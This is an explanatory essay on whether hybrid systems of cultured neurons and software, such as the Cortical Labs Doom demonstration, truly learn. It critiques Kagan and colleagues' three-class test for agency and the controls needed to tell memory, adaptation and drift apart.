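Cole's warning that the decoder can start to choose the moves itself is about an optional version with an extra layer of artificial neurons. He suspected that the random spikes he had used in testing might be the cause, and recommended checking the zero-bias setting with ablations on real hardware.

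Scientific American also reports that the hybrid system outperformed the learning algorithm on its own. The article gives no scores and does not describe how the algorithm ran without the neurons. Cognitive Wonderland found no published comparison with an algorithm that controls the game directly. If "on its own" means with the spikes replaced by noise, the comparison is unfair, because the noise cuts the algorithm off from the game. A fairer test would let the encoder choose among the 54 actions itself, with the same amount of practice. Even if the hybrid won that test, the result would show only that the culture was useful, not that it had learned, because a culture that never changed might still help by transforming the encoder's signals.

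### 601 episodes without any neurons

The trade magazine R&D World then tried the ablations without a culture. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, describes 451 episodes of the game on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, and 150 on a MacBook. The H100 episodes used 15 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Scores could go as low as −1,000, and Buntz counted anything above −600 as a breakthrough.

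| Input to the decoder (H100 episodes) | Episodes above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Signal intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

The MacBook results showed the same pattern and included the only positive score, +160, which came with the signal intact. The character never killed anything under any condition, so higher scores came from surviving longer. Results varied widely between seeds, and some seeds showed no improvement in any condition. Episodes that share a seed are not independent, so the effective sample size of the H100 comparison is closer to 15, the number of seeds, than to 451, the number of episodes.

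Buntz concludes that the "structured signal matters" and that the decoder is not playing the game while ignoring its input. He also says that software-only runs cannot show that living neurons learn. Even his more modest conclusion about the decoder is easier to judge if we know what the "intact" signal was.

There was no culture, so the spikes had to come from a simulator. In documentation released with an early version in August 2025, Cortical Labs says that the simulator generates random spikes based on a Poisson distribution unless the user supplies a recording. The random spikes arrive at unpredictable moments but at a steady average rate. PyPI, the site that distributes the simulator, lists a newer version from 21 February 2026, ten days before Buntz's article. In later documentation, Cortical Labs still gives random spikes as the default and says that users who want simulated neurons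 to respond to stimulation can write their own source of spikes.

Buntz does not mention a recording or a custom source, so the spikes were probably random. If so, the encoder's pulses had no effect on the spikes, which carried no information about the game. A recording would have had the same problem, because its spikes would already be fixed.

The "intact" and ablated conditions therefore probably both gave the decoder random input, though of different kinds that could still have different effects. With the simulator's default settings, each electrode produces about 1.25 spikes a second. At ten readings a second, a group of three electrodes would usually give a count of 0 and sometimes 1 or 2, while the ablation supplies fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A decoder might learn different habits from these inputs, such as moving backward more often, and some habits keep a character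 alive longer. The gap could also be partly due to chance, given how much results varied between seeds.

The experiment shows that the score depends on what enters the decoder. But any learning in those 601 episodes must have happened in software, because nothing else could learn. The intact signal can evidently produce an advantage without any living cells, so the same advantage on a real CL1 would not be evidence that the tissue had learned.

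Running the same code on both systems does not remove this difference. Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) describe Cortical Labs' programming interface in *CL API*. They promise that a command means the same thing in the simulator as on a CL1, but they explicitly do not promise that the cells will respond the same way each time.

### The missing control

The most important missing control is a culture that can still fire but cannot learn. Drugs can block some forms of plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons. For example, several drugs block the NMDA receptor, a protein that many kinds of strengthening depend on. If a system with a drug-treated culture improved as much as one with a normal culture, the improvement probably came from the software.

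Researchers could combine this control with freezing the encoder and decoder together partway through training. The table gives invented results for the four combinations, as gains in average score over the same period.

| | Software can learn | Software frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal culture | 100 | 10 |
| Culture with plasticity blocked | 60 | 0 |

In this example, the score rises by 60 points when only the software can learn, by 10 when only the culture can, and by 100 when both can. The extra 30 points perhaps arise because the decoder learns to use new responses that the neurons develop. There is no uniquely correct way to divide those 30 points between the cells and the software, but saying that "the neurons learned to play" would credit the culture with all 100.

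The experiment would be difficult to do well. Drugs that block plasticity usually also affect how neurons fire, so a blocked culture might do badly because it relays signals poorly. Before training, researchers would need to check that blocked and unblocked cultures responded similarly to the encoder's pulses. They would also need many cultures, because those prepared in the same way can behave differently. A drug may also leave some forms of plasticity intact.

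Hogan and colleagues warn that irregular timing in the interface software can produce effects that look like plasticity, giving a false impression of learning. By default, their system stops with an error if the user's code falls behind the electrodes. It also records when each pulse began, so researchers can check whether the stimulation changed before concluding that the cells did.

### How to state a boundary

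A report on a hybrid system can avoid most of this confusion by describing its frame in a few steps:

1. List every part that affects the system's output, including encoders, decoders and people who adjust settings during the experiment.
2. Say which parts are inside the boundary, and what crosses it in each direction.
3. Name the causes that the experimenters manipulated, the goal and who chose it, and the kind of change that counts as adaptation.
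4. For each part that can change, say whether it was free to change, frozen or blocked during the measurement.
5. Repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable boundary, and report whether the result changes.
6. Attribute the result to the smallest part that the controls isolate.

For the Doom demonstration, the published evidence supports drawing the system's boundary around the encoder, the culture and the decoder together. Game information enters this combined system and actions leave it. The programmers chose the goal, all three parts could change during normal training, and neither ablation isolates the culture's effect. According to Cole, the combined system improved at the game, but how much of the improvement came from the neurons is unknown.

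## Sorting systems by how they process information: the three-class test

The Doom character's scores could not show which part of the system had learned. In a proposal posted online in January 2026, Kagan and colleagues instead sort systems into three classes by how the past affects the way a system turns input into output. They argue that only a system in the highest class can be an agent.

### Why behaviour can mislead

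Kagan and colleagues consider many definitions of agency circular because they start from what a system visibly does. They treat agency as a capacity to act, and behaviour as what observers see when a system uses that capacity. Researchers who infer the capacity from behaviour alone will call anything that behaves the right way an agent, however it works inside.

Behaviour can also hide a capacity. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and an injured person may be unable to make the movement they intend. An observer who only counts winnings or movements would underestimate both.

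The problem is worse with few observations. The four amplifiers in the earlier table all turn a first input of 3 into 6, so a single trial does not reveal that one has a memory and two adapt.

Another of Kagan and colleagues' examples comes from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024), which describes simulated agents whose reward is variety, rather than the points or food that most learning programs pursue. In the simplest version, an agent's reward at each step is the entropy of its own choice of action, so choosing unpredictably among nine moves brings more reward than always making the same one. A dead agent has no choices left and gets no reward, so the agents avoid dying even without a separate reward for survival.

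One simulation had four rooms, each with food in a corner. The variety-seeking agent wandered through all four but headed straight for food when its energy was low. Someone who saw only those trips would conclude that food was its goal. An agent that did pursue food spent most of its time near one source. In another simulation, a mouse could draw a cat away from the food by running around an obstacle. The variety-seeking mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time.

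Kagan and colleagues point out that the two kinds of agent can perform equally well despite their different mechanisms. But the equal performance was partly by design, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the reward-seeking agents just enough random moves to match the other agents' lifespans. The mouse example also shows that behaviour can be informative if observers record enough of it, because the direction of the runs distinguished two agents that survived equally long.

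### The three classes as equations

In the equations below, I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output, and ε(t) is random noise that averages zero. A Class I system follows

R(t) = a(t) I(t) + ε(t)

In this class of system, the output is the input multiplied by a gain, a(t), plus noise. The gain can change over time, but never because of the input. A radio's volume knob works like this, since the listener sets it and the music has no effect on it. Kagan and colleagues also put simple reflexes and ordinary resistors in this class, along with Rube Goldberg machines, in which a rolling ball might tip a bucket that pulls a string that lights a lamp. Adding steps to such a machine does not change its class.

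A Class II system follows

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T is a fixed rule that can do more than multiply. Only the current input appears in the equation, but T can also use an internal state left by earlier inputs. One example is a low-pass filter made from a resistor and a capacitor. The capacitor stores charge from earlier input, so the output follows slow changes in voltage and smooths out fast ones. The filter applies the same rule to every signal, however long it has been running.

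Kagan and colleagues suggest that one form of blindsight may also be Class II. People with this condition respond to things in front of them despite damage to the visual cortex, but are not aware of seeing them and report no sense of agency over their responses. Visual signals take another route to the parts of the brain that control movement, and Kagan and colleagues think this route transforms the signals according to preset criteria. This is speculative, because a lack of awareness does not show that the criteria are fixed.

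A Class III system needs two equations:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

The first equation is the same as for Class II, except that the rule now has a time index. In the second, G is the update procedure, which computes the next rule from the current rule and the current output.

The amplifier whose gain drops after each output is a simple case. Its rule T multiplies the input by the gain, and G subtracts a tenth of the output from the gain. After the first output of 6 in the earlier table, G lowers the gain from 2 to 1.4.

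The gain can change in both Class I and Class III systems, so the class depends on what causes the change. A system whose gain falls every evening because of a timer can be in Class I, but one whose gain falls because of its own output belongs in Class III.

Kagan and colleagues' examples of Class III include models of biological neural networks and Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons it joins are active together. They also include recurrent neural networks, artificial networks that feed some of their activity back into themselves. A recurrent network fits the Class III equations while training changes its weights, but is harder to classify once engineers freeze those weights.

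### What counts as a non-invertible change

Kagan and colleagues also describe the classes by what happens to information. A Class II system makes a "qualitative, non-invertible change" to the information it receives, and in a Class III system that change can itself adapt.

A change is invertible if anyone who knows the rule can work out the input from the output. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is invertible, because 68 °F can only come from 20 °C. Rounding to the nearest degree is not, because a reading of 20 °C could have been 19.8 or 20.3. Class I systems are supposed to be invertible apart from noise. If an amplifier doubles its input and the output is 6, the input must have been 3.

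Memory can also make an output ambiguous. The amplifier that adds half the previous input before doubling outputs 9 if it receives a 3 after a 3 or a 4.5 after a 0. Someone who has the complete record of outputs and knows the starting state can recover the inputs one by one. Many systems with memory are therefore non-invertible only if you look at a single moment.

The word "qualitative" is less clear. Kagan and colleagues contrast scaling a signal with reshaping it, filtering it or applying a threshold, but they do not formally define the term, and some of their examples do not fit. They say a Class II rule can apply thresholds, yet they put a thermostat in Class I even if it uses several. They also put decision trees in Class I. A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input, and many different inputs can lead to the same output, so one cannot recover the input from the output.

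The scheme is more consistent if a system's class depends only on memory and adaptation. The tests also measure memory and change, and none measures whether anyone could recover the input.

### Three simulated devices

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device for each class. They call the Class I device a thermostat, but a timer, not temperature, flips its switch between "on" and "off" at regular intervals. Each position has its own gain. If the gains were 2 and 0.5, for example, an input of 3 would give an output of 6 or 1.5, depending only on the timer. They gave the device a square wave, which alternates abruptly between a positive and a negative value. The output changed sign at the same instants as the input, and earlier inputs had no effect on it.

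The Class II device is a memristor. Caravelli and Carbajal (2018), in *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders*, compare memristors to a pipe containing a sponge that swells as it absorbs water, so that the flow depends on how much water has already gone through. In the simulated memristor, current lowers the resistance if it flows in one direction and raises it in the other. If x is the internal state, the device follows

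resistance = R_off (1 − x) + R_on x

rate of change of x = (R_off / β) × current − αx

R_off and R_on are the high and low limits of the resistance. The current pushes x up or down, and β sets how strongly. The last term makes x leak back toward zero at a rate set by α.

Suppose the resistance limits are 1,000 and 100 ohms, β is 10 volt-seconds, α is 5% per second and x starts at zero. A steady 1 volt initially drives 1 milliamp through the device. That current raises x to about 0.1 after one second, which lowers the resistance to 910 ohms and raises the current to 1.10 milliamps. Repeating the calculation for each of the next two seconds gives 1.23 and then 1.40 milliamps. The output rises by 40% in three seconds although the input is constant.

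Under a square wave, the current changed gradually after each jump, and the shape of each cycle depended on the previous cycle. Kagan and colleagues still count the rule as fixed, because the equations and the values of α, β and the two limits never change.

They call this device an "ideal memristor", but Caravelli and Carbajal reserve that term for a device whose state depends only on the total charge that has passed through it. The simulated device's state leaks away, so it also depends on when the charge passed, and Caravelli and Carbajal would call the device a memristive system. The name does not affect its class, since it has memory and a fixed rule.

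The Class III device adds two slow adjustments to the same memristor. The voltage across the memristor is no longer simply the external input, but

voltage = A × input + b

A is an adjustable input gain, which Kagan and colleagues call the amplitude, and b is an adjustable bias. Both depend on running averages of the memristor's recent activity, in which recent moments count more than earlier ones. The bias follows

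rate of change of b = γ_b × (target state − average state)

where γ_b sets the speed of the adjustment. If the target is 0.5, the average is 0.3 and γ_b is 0.1 volts per second, the bias rises by 0.02 volts per second. A higher bias pushes x up, which brings the average closer to the target. The amplitude follows

rate of change of A = γ_A × (variability − target variability)

where the variability is the recent variance of x(1 − x), a quantity that is largest when x is halfway between its limits.

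The two adjustments appear to work in opposite ways. The bias adjustment corrects departures from its target. But if γ_A is positive, the amplitude grows when the variability is too high, and a larger amplitude will usually increase the variability further. Kagan and colleagues say both adjustments help the device stay stable and responsive, which would make more sense for the amplitude if γ_A were negative.

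They call this device a memristive bioreceptor, because sensory cells also adjust their sensitivity during long stimulation. It adapts but does not learn, since it has no task or reward. Under a square wave, its output was curved like the plain memristor's, but less, and the whole waveform drifted upward from cycle to cycle.

As with the adaptive amplifiers, an observer could redescribe the bioreceptor's changing rule as a fixed one, which would put the device in Class II. Kagan and colleagues avoid this by treating x as the state, and A and b as part of the transformation rule. The device also differs slightly from the general Class III equations, because A and b respond to the internal state instead of directly to the output.

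### Input-output loops

Kagan and colleagues then put the three devices through three tests. They criticise definitions based on behaviour, but each test requires only a record of inputs and outputs. Unlike in ordinary observation, the experimenter controls the input and looks for changes in how the device responds, whether or not it succeeds at anything. The table gives the results.

| Device | Output plotted against input | Fitted gain and bias | Zero-crossing lag |
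|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on a timer (Class I) | Two fixed straight lines | Constant | Zero |
| Memristor (Class II) | A loop that repeats | Constant after an initial change | Small, with a constant size |
| Memristive bioreceptor (Class III) | A loop that drifts | Both keep changing | Small but growing |

The loop test is meant to detect memory. The experimenter applies a sine wave and plots the output against the input. A device with no memory and a constant gain produces a single straight line, because each input always gives the same output. The thermostat produced two lines, one for each position of its switch.

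In each cycle, the voltage across a memristor passes through 0.5 volts once while rising and once while falling. The current that flows in between changes the resistance, so the same voltage produces a different current the second time. The rising and falling halves of the cycle trace separate curves that form a loop. The curves meet at the origin because no current flows through a memristor without a voltage across it.

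Kagan and colleagues plotted only the last 50 seconds of a 130-second simulation, to let initial effects die away. The plain memristor retraced the same loop throughout, while the bioreceptor's loop gradually moved and changed shape, which the researchers interpret as memory with adaptation. The horizontal axis shows the voltage across the memristor for both devices, and in the bioreceptor this voltage already includes the changing amplitude and bias.

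The result also depends on the frequency of the sine wave. Lipan, Neuhaus and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Phase-Topology Classification of Memristor Hysteresis Loops via Self-Crossings* using a number, p, equal to 2π times the frequency times the time the device's state takes to adjust. If p is far below 1, the state keeps up with the voltage and there is no loop. If p is far above 1, the state barely changes during a cycle and the device looks like an ordinary resistor. Loops are most prominent when p is near 1. For a device that takes one second to adjust, that means a frequency of about 0.16 Hz, or one cycle every six seconds, so an experimenter who tested it only at 10 Hz could easily miss its memory.

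Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a loop does not show how much a system retains or for how long. They recommend other measures for that, such as how strongly the output correlates with its own earlier values.

### Fitting a line to a moving window

The regression test is meant to detect adaptation. The input is a sine wave that speeds up smoothly from 0.1 Hz to 10 Hz. The experimenter takes the first four seconds of the recording and fits a straight line to the output as a function of the input:

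output ≈ m × input + b

The slope m is the local gain and b is the local bias. If the output rises from −1.5 to 2.5 as the input rises from −1 to 1, the gain is 2 and the bias is 0.5. The experimenter then moves the window forward one second and fits a new line, repeating this to the end. Each window shares three of its four seconds with the next, so the estimates change smoothly.

The four-second window is a compromise. At 0.1 Hz, a cycle takes ten seconds, so the window contains 40% of one. By the end of the sweep, it contains about 40 cycles. In a much shorter window, the input might hardly vary, which would make the slope unreliable, while a much longer one could average out the changes the test is supposed to find.

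The thermostat's fitted gain and bias stayed constant, even though the device has two gains. This can happen if the switch flips many times within each window, because the fit then gives a steady average. The memristor's gain changed at first and then levelled off, as expected from the work on loops, because a memristor behaves more like an ordinary resistor as the frequency rises.

The bioreceptor's gain fell for about five seconds and then rose clearly between about 30 and 40 seconds. Its bias settled near zero, drifted upward and later fell. Kagan and colleagues attribute these changes to adaptation because the plain memristor received the same input and did not show them.

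The comparison supports that explanation for these two devices, which differ only in the added adjustments. An experimenter testing an unfamiliar system would have no matched device for comparison, so a changing fit would be weaker evidence. The input changes throughout the sweep, and a fixed system can respond differently to fast and slow signals. Bharioke and Chklovskii (2015), in *Automatic Adaptation to Fast Input Changes in a Time-Invariant Neural Circuit*, describe a model neural circuit whose fitted response changes with its input although all its internal properties stay the same.

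### Timing the zero crossings

For the last test, Kagan and colleagues returned to the square wave. Each time the input changed sign, they recorded when it crossed zero and when the output did. The lag is

lag = time of output crossing − time of input crossing

The output trails the input when the lag is positive and leads it when the lag is negative. A constant lag suggests a fixed response, and a changing lag suggests adaptation.

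The thermostat's lag was zero at every crossing. The memristor's lag was small and constant in size. The bioreceptor's lag alternated between positive and negative and grew steadily in size, although it remained small. Kagan and colleagues call this growth "a clear signature of time-dependent internal dynamics".

The memristor's lag is puzzling because its current should be zero whenever its voltage is. When the voltage jumps from negative to positive, the current should change sign at the same instant. The lag probably comes from the way Kagan and colleagues estimated the crossing times. A simulation calculates values only at separate moments, so they drew a straight line between the output values on either side of each jump and took the point where it crossed zero as the crossing time. The line crosses zero halfway between the two moments if the current goes from −1 to 1, but earlier if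 it goes from −0.8 to 1.2.

A bias that added 0.2 to both values in the first pair would produce the second pair. On the next jump, from 1.2 back to −0.8, the line would cross later than halfway. A growing bias would so produce lags that alternate in sign and increase in size, as the bioreceptor's did. The test may still have detected a real change in the device, but it was probably the change in bias that the regression had already found rather than a growing delay.

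### What a Class III result would establish

Kagan and colleagues claim that Class III processing is necessary for agency under a range of plausible definitions, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. Their own bioreceptor, for example, adapts without pursuing any task. They also do not quantify adaptation precisely. Information-processing capacity, an older measure with a similar name, is numerical, but it measures which functions of past input a system can compute.

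Kagan and colleagues built each simulated device to belong to a particular class, and the tests gave a different pattern for each. This shows that the tests can separate three known examples, but it isn't evidence about agency. The claim that every agent must be in Class III is philosophical and depends on which definition of agency a person accepts.

It is reasonable to connect agency with adaptation because a system with a fixed rule can handle only the situations its rule covers, while an adaptive one may cope when conditions change. Requiring adaptation also gives a plausible result for bacteria that swim toward food, which Barandiaran and colleagues accept as agents. These bacteria become less sensitive to a chemical after long exposure to it, so they would probably count as adaptive.

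Other cases are harder. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to deliver boxes and then freeze its weights. The robot can still steer around a fallen shelf and reach its destination. If nothing else in it adapts, it falls below Class III as soon as the weights are frozen, even though its next delivery may look identical to its last. Under Dung's account, which requires only minimal goal-directedness, the robot would seem to remain an agent. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the robot is carrying out decisions that it or its designers made earlier.

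Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' variety-seeking agents raise the same problem. In the rooms and the cat-and-mouse game, the researchers calculated the best probabilities for every action in advance, so the agents followed a fixed rule. Their energy level carried some information about the past, which makes them Class II at most. If agency requires Class III, these agents have none, yet Kagan and colleagues write that such agents "could be said to have greater agency" than agents that pursue external rewards.

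Kagan and colleagues have not yet applied the tests to a neural culture, a neuromorphic chip or a trained machine learning model. Each simulated device has one input and one output. To test a culture, researchers would first have to choose which stimulation counts as the input and which spikes count as the output.

Kagan and colleagues hope that the classes will help researchers describe what cultures are doing and predict which network structures can transform information in varied ways. Such descriptions would also be useful to Kagan's employer, Cortical Labs. The paper also briefly discusses what the classes might contribute to ethics.

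Kagan and colleagues also propose a medical use for the test. The perturbational complexity index measures how far the brain's response to a stimulus can be compressed, as a computer compresses a file. Researchers have proposed that high scores predict consciousness in patients who otherwise appear comatose. Kagan and colleagues note that a system of any class could affect this score, even one that produces random activity whenever a stimulus is strong enough. They suggest varying the stimulus to find out whether a patient's brain shows Class I, II or III processing.

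## How the three-class test goes wrong, and the controls it needs

Kagan and colleagues knew in advance which of their simulated devices adapted, but someone testing an unfamiliar chip or neural culture does not know whether it adapts, and the tests can put it in the wrong class. An older problem is that a system's class can change when somebody rewrites its equations.

### Rewriting a changing rule as a fixed one

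Take the earlier amplifier whose gain drops after each output by a tenth of that output. If x is the input, y the output and w the gain, then

y = w x

next w = w − 0.1 y

On this description, the rule is "multiply by w". The amplifier's own output changes the rule, so the amplifier is in Class III. But y is just w times x, so the second line is the same as

next w = w (1 − 0.1 x)

We can also treat w as a stored value, like the charge on a capacitor. The amplifier then has one state, w, and a fixed rule, which is to output w times x and then multiply w by 1 − 0.1x. Memory with a fixed rule makes it Class II. No record of inputs and outputs could favour one description over the other, because both use the same equations.

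The general Class III equations can be rewritten in the same way. G, the procedure that updates the rule, is fixed, so an observer can store the current rule as part of the state and treat G as part of a larger rule. Kagan and colleagues nearly do this when they call the transformation "a state variable updated after each output". If G also changed, the observer could store G in the state too.

Describing a system differently can also move it to a higher class. Kagan and colleagues put the plain memristor in Class II because its equations and constants never change, but the same is true of the bioreceptor, which they put in Class III. The memristor also fits the Class III equations if it is described as a resistor whose resistance changes according to its output, the current through it. Kagan and colleagues do not consider this description, and their argument for separating the two devices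 fails under it.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, observed in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that many people thought a machine could not be both fully determined and able to reorganise itself, although the nervous system seems to be both. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises his answers. In 1947 he showed that a system's organisation can appear to change if some of its variables stay constant for a while and then jump. By 1962 he was arguing that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. If a change in the system's rule depends on its current state, the observer has only found a different rule, which doesn't change. If the change depends on an outside input, the system is not reorganising itself, and including the source of that input in the system leads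 back to an unchanging rule.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of this for learning programs. It defines an agent as a function that takes the whole history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. The function stays the same however much the program learns, because the history already contains everything it learns from. The paper then describes learning as switching between simpler policies, and proves that any agent fits this description in infinitely many ways. For example, a program that alternates between left and right whatever it observes could be described as switching between "always left" and "always right".

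Another approach gives a single preferred description of each system, but no system falls in Class III under it. The method treats two pasts as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. For a process whose statistics stay constant over time, this gives a unique smallest model with fixed probabilities of moving between states. A process that alternates endlessly between 0 and 1 needs two states, or 1 bit of memory, while a biased coin needs one state and 0 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the method to systems with inputs. An amplifier that keeps correcting its gain to hold its output near 3 would get a separate state for every possible gain, so it would have a lot of memory and a fixed rule.

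This is a serious problem for the claim that agency requires Class III, because the test needs a reason to prefer one description of a system over another. If a single Class II description disqualified a system, there would be no agents, since even a brain can be described as a huge state changing under fixed physical laws. If a single Class III description were enough to qualify, the plain memristor would pass, and so would many other simple devices with memory.

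### Ways to choose a description

One option is to call the fast variables the state and the slow ones the rule. *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules* (2007) uses a model in which neurons update about once a millisecond and the connections between them update once every 10,000 steps, or about every ten seconds. The connections are constant between updates, so they can naturally be treated as the rule. The bioreceptor's input gain and bias also change more slowly than its internal state.

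But slow variables are not always what people mean by a rule. The example memristor's state leaks away at 5% per second, so it takes about 20 seconds to fall to 37% of its starting value. It changes more slowly than the connections in the Hebbian model, yet Kagan and colleagues count it as state. Adaptation can also be fast. Bharioke and Chklovskii cite experiments in which sensory neurons took no more than 100 milliseconds to change how they filtered a signal. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes artificial networks that use rapidly changing connection strengths as short-term memory, so the same numbers are both weights and state.

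Researchers can also freeze the variables they suspect make up the rule, then repeat the test. Fixing the bioreceptor's input gain and bias would leave an ordinary memristor, which has memory but no longer adapts, showing that memory and adaptation have separate mechanisms. Fixing w in the amplifier would remove both, because both are the same number. One could reserve Class III for systems in which freezing removes the lasting change but leaves a shorter memory intact. Kagan and colleagues do not propose this, and it would exclude the amplifier, which qualifies under their equations.

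Freezing a variable in software may take one line of code. On an analogue chip it may require an extra circuit, and in a neural culture it requires drugs with side effects. Freezing also works only on variables the experimenter knows about.

The last option is to write the description down before the experiment, so that nobody can pick it afterwards to get the class they wanted. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) classifies systems by which of their rules they change, and a system counts as changing none only relative to a specified timescale and boundary. Koch adds that enlarging the boundary changes what is under study. If a network and its training algorithm together modify the network's weights, it does not follow that the network modifies itself. A description fixed in advance may still be a poor one.

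Freezing is the most informative of these because it tests the description against the system. Researchers still need a timescale and a list of variables to decide what to freeze, and the result holds only for that list.

### A fixed filter that looks adaptive

In Kagan and colleagues' regression test, the input speeds up from 0.1 to 10 Hz. They do not report running the test on the low-pass filter, one of their Class II examples, but a short calculation shows that the filter would seem to adapt.

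The filter shrinks a sine wave and delays it. If f is the frequency and f_c is the filter's cutoff, the output's amplitude is 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²) times the input's. The output also lags by an angle whose cosine is that same number. A straight-line fit picks up only the part of the output that rises and falls in step with the input, which is the amplitude times the cosine:

fitted slope = 1 / (1 + (f/f_c)²)

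The table gives the results for a cutoff of 1 Hz.

| Frequency | Output amplitude | Lag | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.995 | 6° | 0.99 |
| 1 Hz | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 3 Hz | 0.32 | 72° | 0.10 |
| 10 Hz | 0.10 | 84° | 0.01 |

The slope falls a hundredfold even though the resistor, the capacitor and the rule stay the same. The formula applies to fits that cover whole cycles. At the slow end of the sweep, a four-second window covers less than half a cycle, so the estimate also depends on which part of the wave the window covers.

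Swapping the resistor and the capacitor makes a high-pass filter, whose fitted slope rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over the same sweep. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the bioreceptor's gain rose because it starts adapting once the frequency is high enough, though an unfamiliar device with a rising gain might just be a high-pass filter. They write that systematic changes in gain would reveal "the presence of memory or adaptation", but a test that detects either one cannot separate Class II from Class III.

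Changing the amount of noise in the input can have a similar effect. *Intrinsic Gain Modulation and Adaptive Neural Coding* (Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall, 2008) simulated neurons with fixed parameters and measured how steeply the firing rate rose with the average input current. The steepness changed with the variance of the input, which the paper calls "intrinsic adaptation". For example, suppose a neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 1. Without noise, its response jumps from never firing to always firing at that threshold. Noise sometimes carries a weak input over the threshold and sometimes pulls a strong one below it, so the firing rate rises gradually instead. If the noise is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation halves the slope at the threshold, even though the threshold stays at 1.

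The neural circuit that Bharioke and Chklovskii modelled has a more useful threshold, which makes the circuit subtract more from its input when that input is more predictable. A main neuron passes on the input minus a prediction, which a second neuron makes from the main neuron's recent output. The second neuron's signal has no effect until it crosses the threshold. Random noise tends to cancel out as the second neuron adds it up, whereas a steady trend accumulates and can cross the threshold. The circuit's measured filter changes much as those of real sensory neurons do, although no connection changes in strength.

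All these false positives come from comparing responses to different inputs. The remedy is to repeat an identical one:

1. Let the system rest, apply a short test signal and record the response.
2. Stimulate the system for longer, in whatever way might make it adapt.
3. Let it rest again, then apply exactly the same test signal.
4. Compare the two responses at matching moments.

The low-pass filter passes this check easily. Its memory fades with a time constant of about 0.16 seconds, so after one second of rest only 0.2% of its earlier charge remains, and both responses look the same. The example memristor needs about 100 seconds of rest to lose more than 99% of its state.

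A rest that is too long can hide real adaptation, because some adaptive changes also fade. For example, bacteria that have become less sensitive to a chemical regain their sensitivity after it disappears. Testing after rests of different lengths would show how long each change lasts, but someone still has to decide how long a change must last to count as a change in the rule.

Kagan and colleagues' loop test is close to this design because it compares successive cycles of the same sine wave. A drifting loop is therefore better evidence of adaptation than a changing gain in the frequency sweep. The test would still be misleading for a device with a fixed rule and a very slow memory, because its loop could keep drifting long after the 80 seconds they allowed for initial effects.

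### Drift and wear

An amplifier that is warming up might lose 1% of its gain every minute, whatever signal passes through it. It is still in Class I, but Kagan and colleagues' tests would suggest that it isn't. The fitted gain, which is the slope of output against input, would slowly fall, and a repeated test signal would get a different response the second time.

Neural cultures are more vulnerable to drift. As *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* points out, they are living systems that need continuous maintenance, and their responses can change as cells age or nutrients run low.

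An unstimulated baseline is a similar system that gets only the test signals. A yoked control gets the same feedback as the tested system, but its actions don't affect that feedback. The invented results below show the average number of spikes in each of three groups of cultures in response to the same test pulse.

| Group | Between the test pulses | First pulse | Second pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
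| Unstimulated | Nothing | 100 | 90 |
| Yoked | A recording of another culture's feedback | 100 | 75 |
| Closed loop | Feedback that depends on the culture's own actions | 100 | 60 |

If the effects simply add up, drift accounts for a loss of 10 spikes, stimulation for another 15, and the link between the closed-loop cultures' actions and their feedback for the last 15. Researchers would need to assign many cultures to the groups at random.

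The yoked control is often too strict for a test of Class III. Yoked cultures also fire when stimulated, and this firing can change their connections, so they may be adapting too. Kagan and colleagues tested the bioreceptor with preset waveforms that its output could not influence. A yoked copy would have received the same waveform and adapted in the same way, so requiring a difference between the two would have wrongly ruled both out of Class III. A comparison with unstimulated cultures is more relevant to Class III, while comparing closed-loop cultures with yoked ones tests whether the consequences of the culture's actions matter.

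Stimulation might also change a system directly, for example by damaging an electrode. To test whether the system's own activity causes the change, researchers could deliver the same stimulation while blocking that activity. They could add a drug that stops a culture's neurons from firing, or disconnect a chip's output from the circuit that updates the rule.

None of these controls excludes wear caused by a system's own activity. The current through an old-fashioned light bulb heats the filament, which raises its resistance several-fold and reduces the current. If the resistance is treated as the bulb's rule, the bulb meets the Class III equations.

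Control engineers use a stricter definition. *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls a control system truly adaptive only if, in addition to ordinary feedback, it has a feedback loop that keeps a performance index (a measure of how well the system is working) at the desired level. The bulb and the amplifier whose gain just keeps falling have no such index, but the amplifier that corrects its gain to bring its output toward 3 arguably does. Adding this requirement to Class III would remove many trivial cases, but it would also bring adaptation closer to learning, which Kagan and colleagues deliberately keep separate.

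### Systems with no clear class

Perfect measurements would still leave some systems without a clear class, including several of Kagan and colleagues' own examples.

Household thermostats usually have a gap between their switching points so they don't click on and off constantly. One set to 20 °C might turn the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. At 20 °C the heater could be on or off, depending on which switching point the room reached last. The thermostat needs 1 bit of memory to keep track of this, which puts it in Class II.

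A thermostat with a single switching point has no memory and fits the verbal definition of Class I, but only the Class II equation describes it. The Class I equation multiplies the input by a gain that doesn't depend on the input. A thermostat that outputs 1 at 19 °C and 0 at 21 °C would need a gain of 1/19 at the first temperature and 0 at the second. An image classifier with frozen weights has the same problem if it processes each picture separately, so this mismatch between definition and equation affects many machine learning models.

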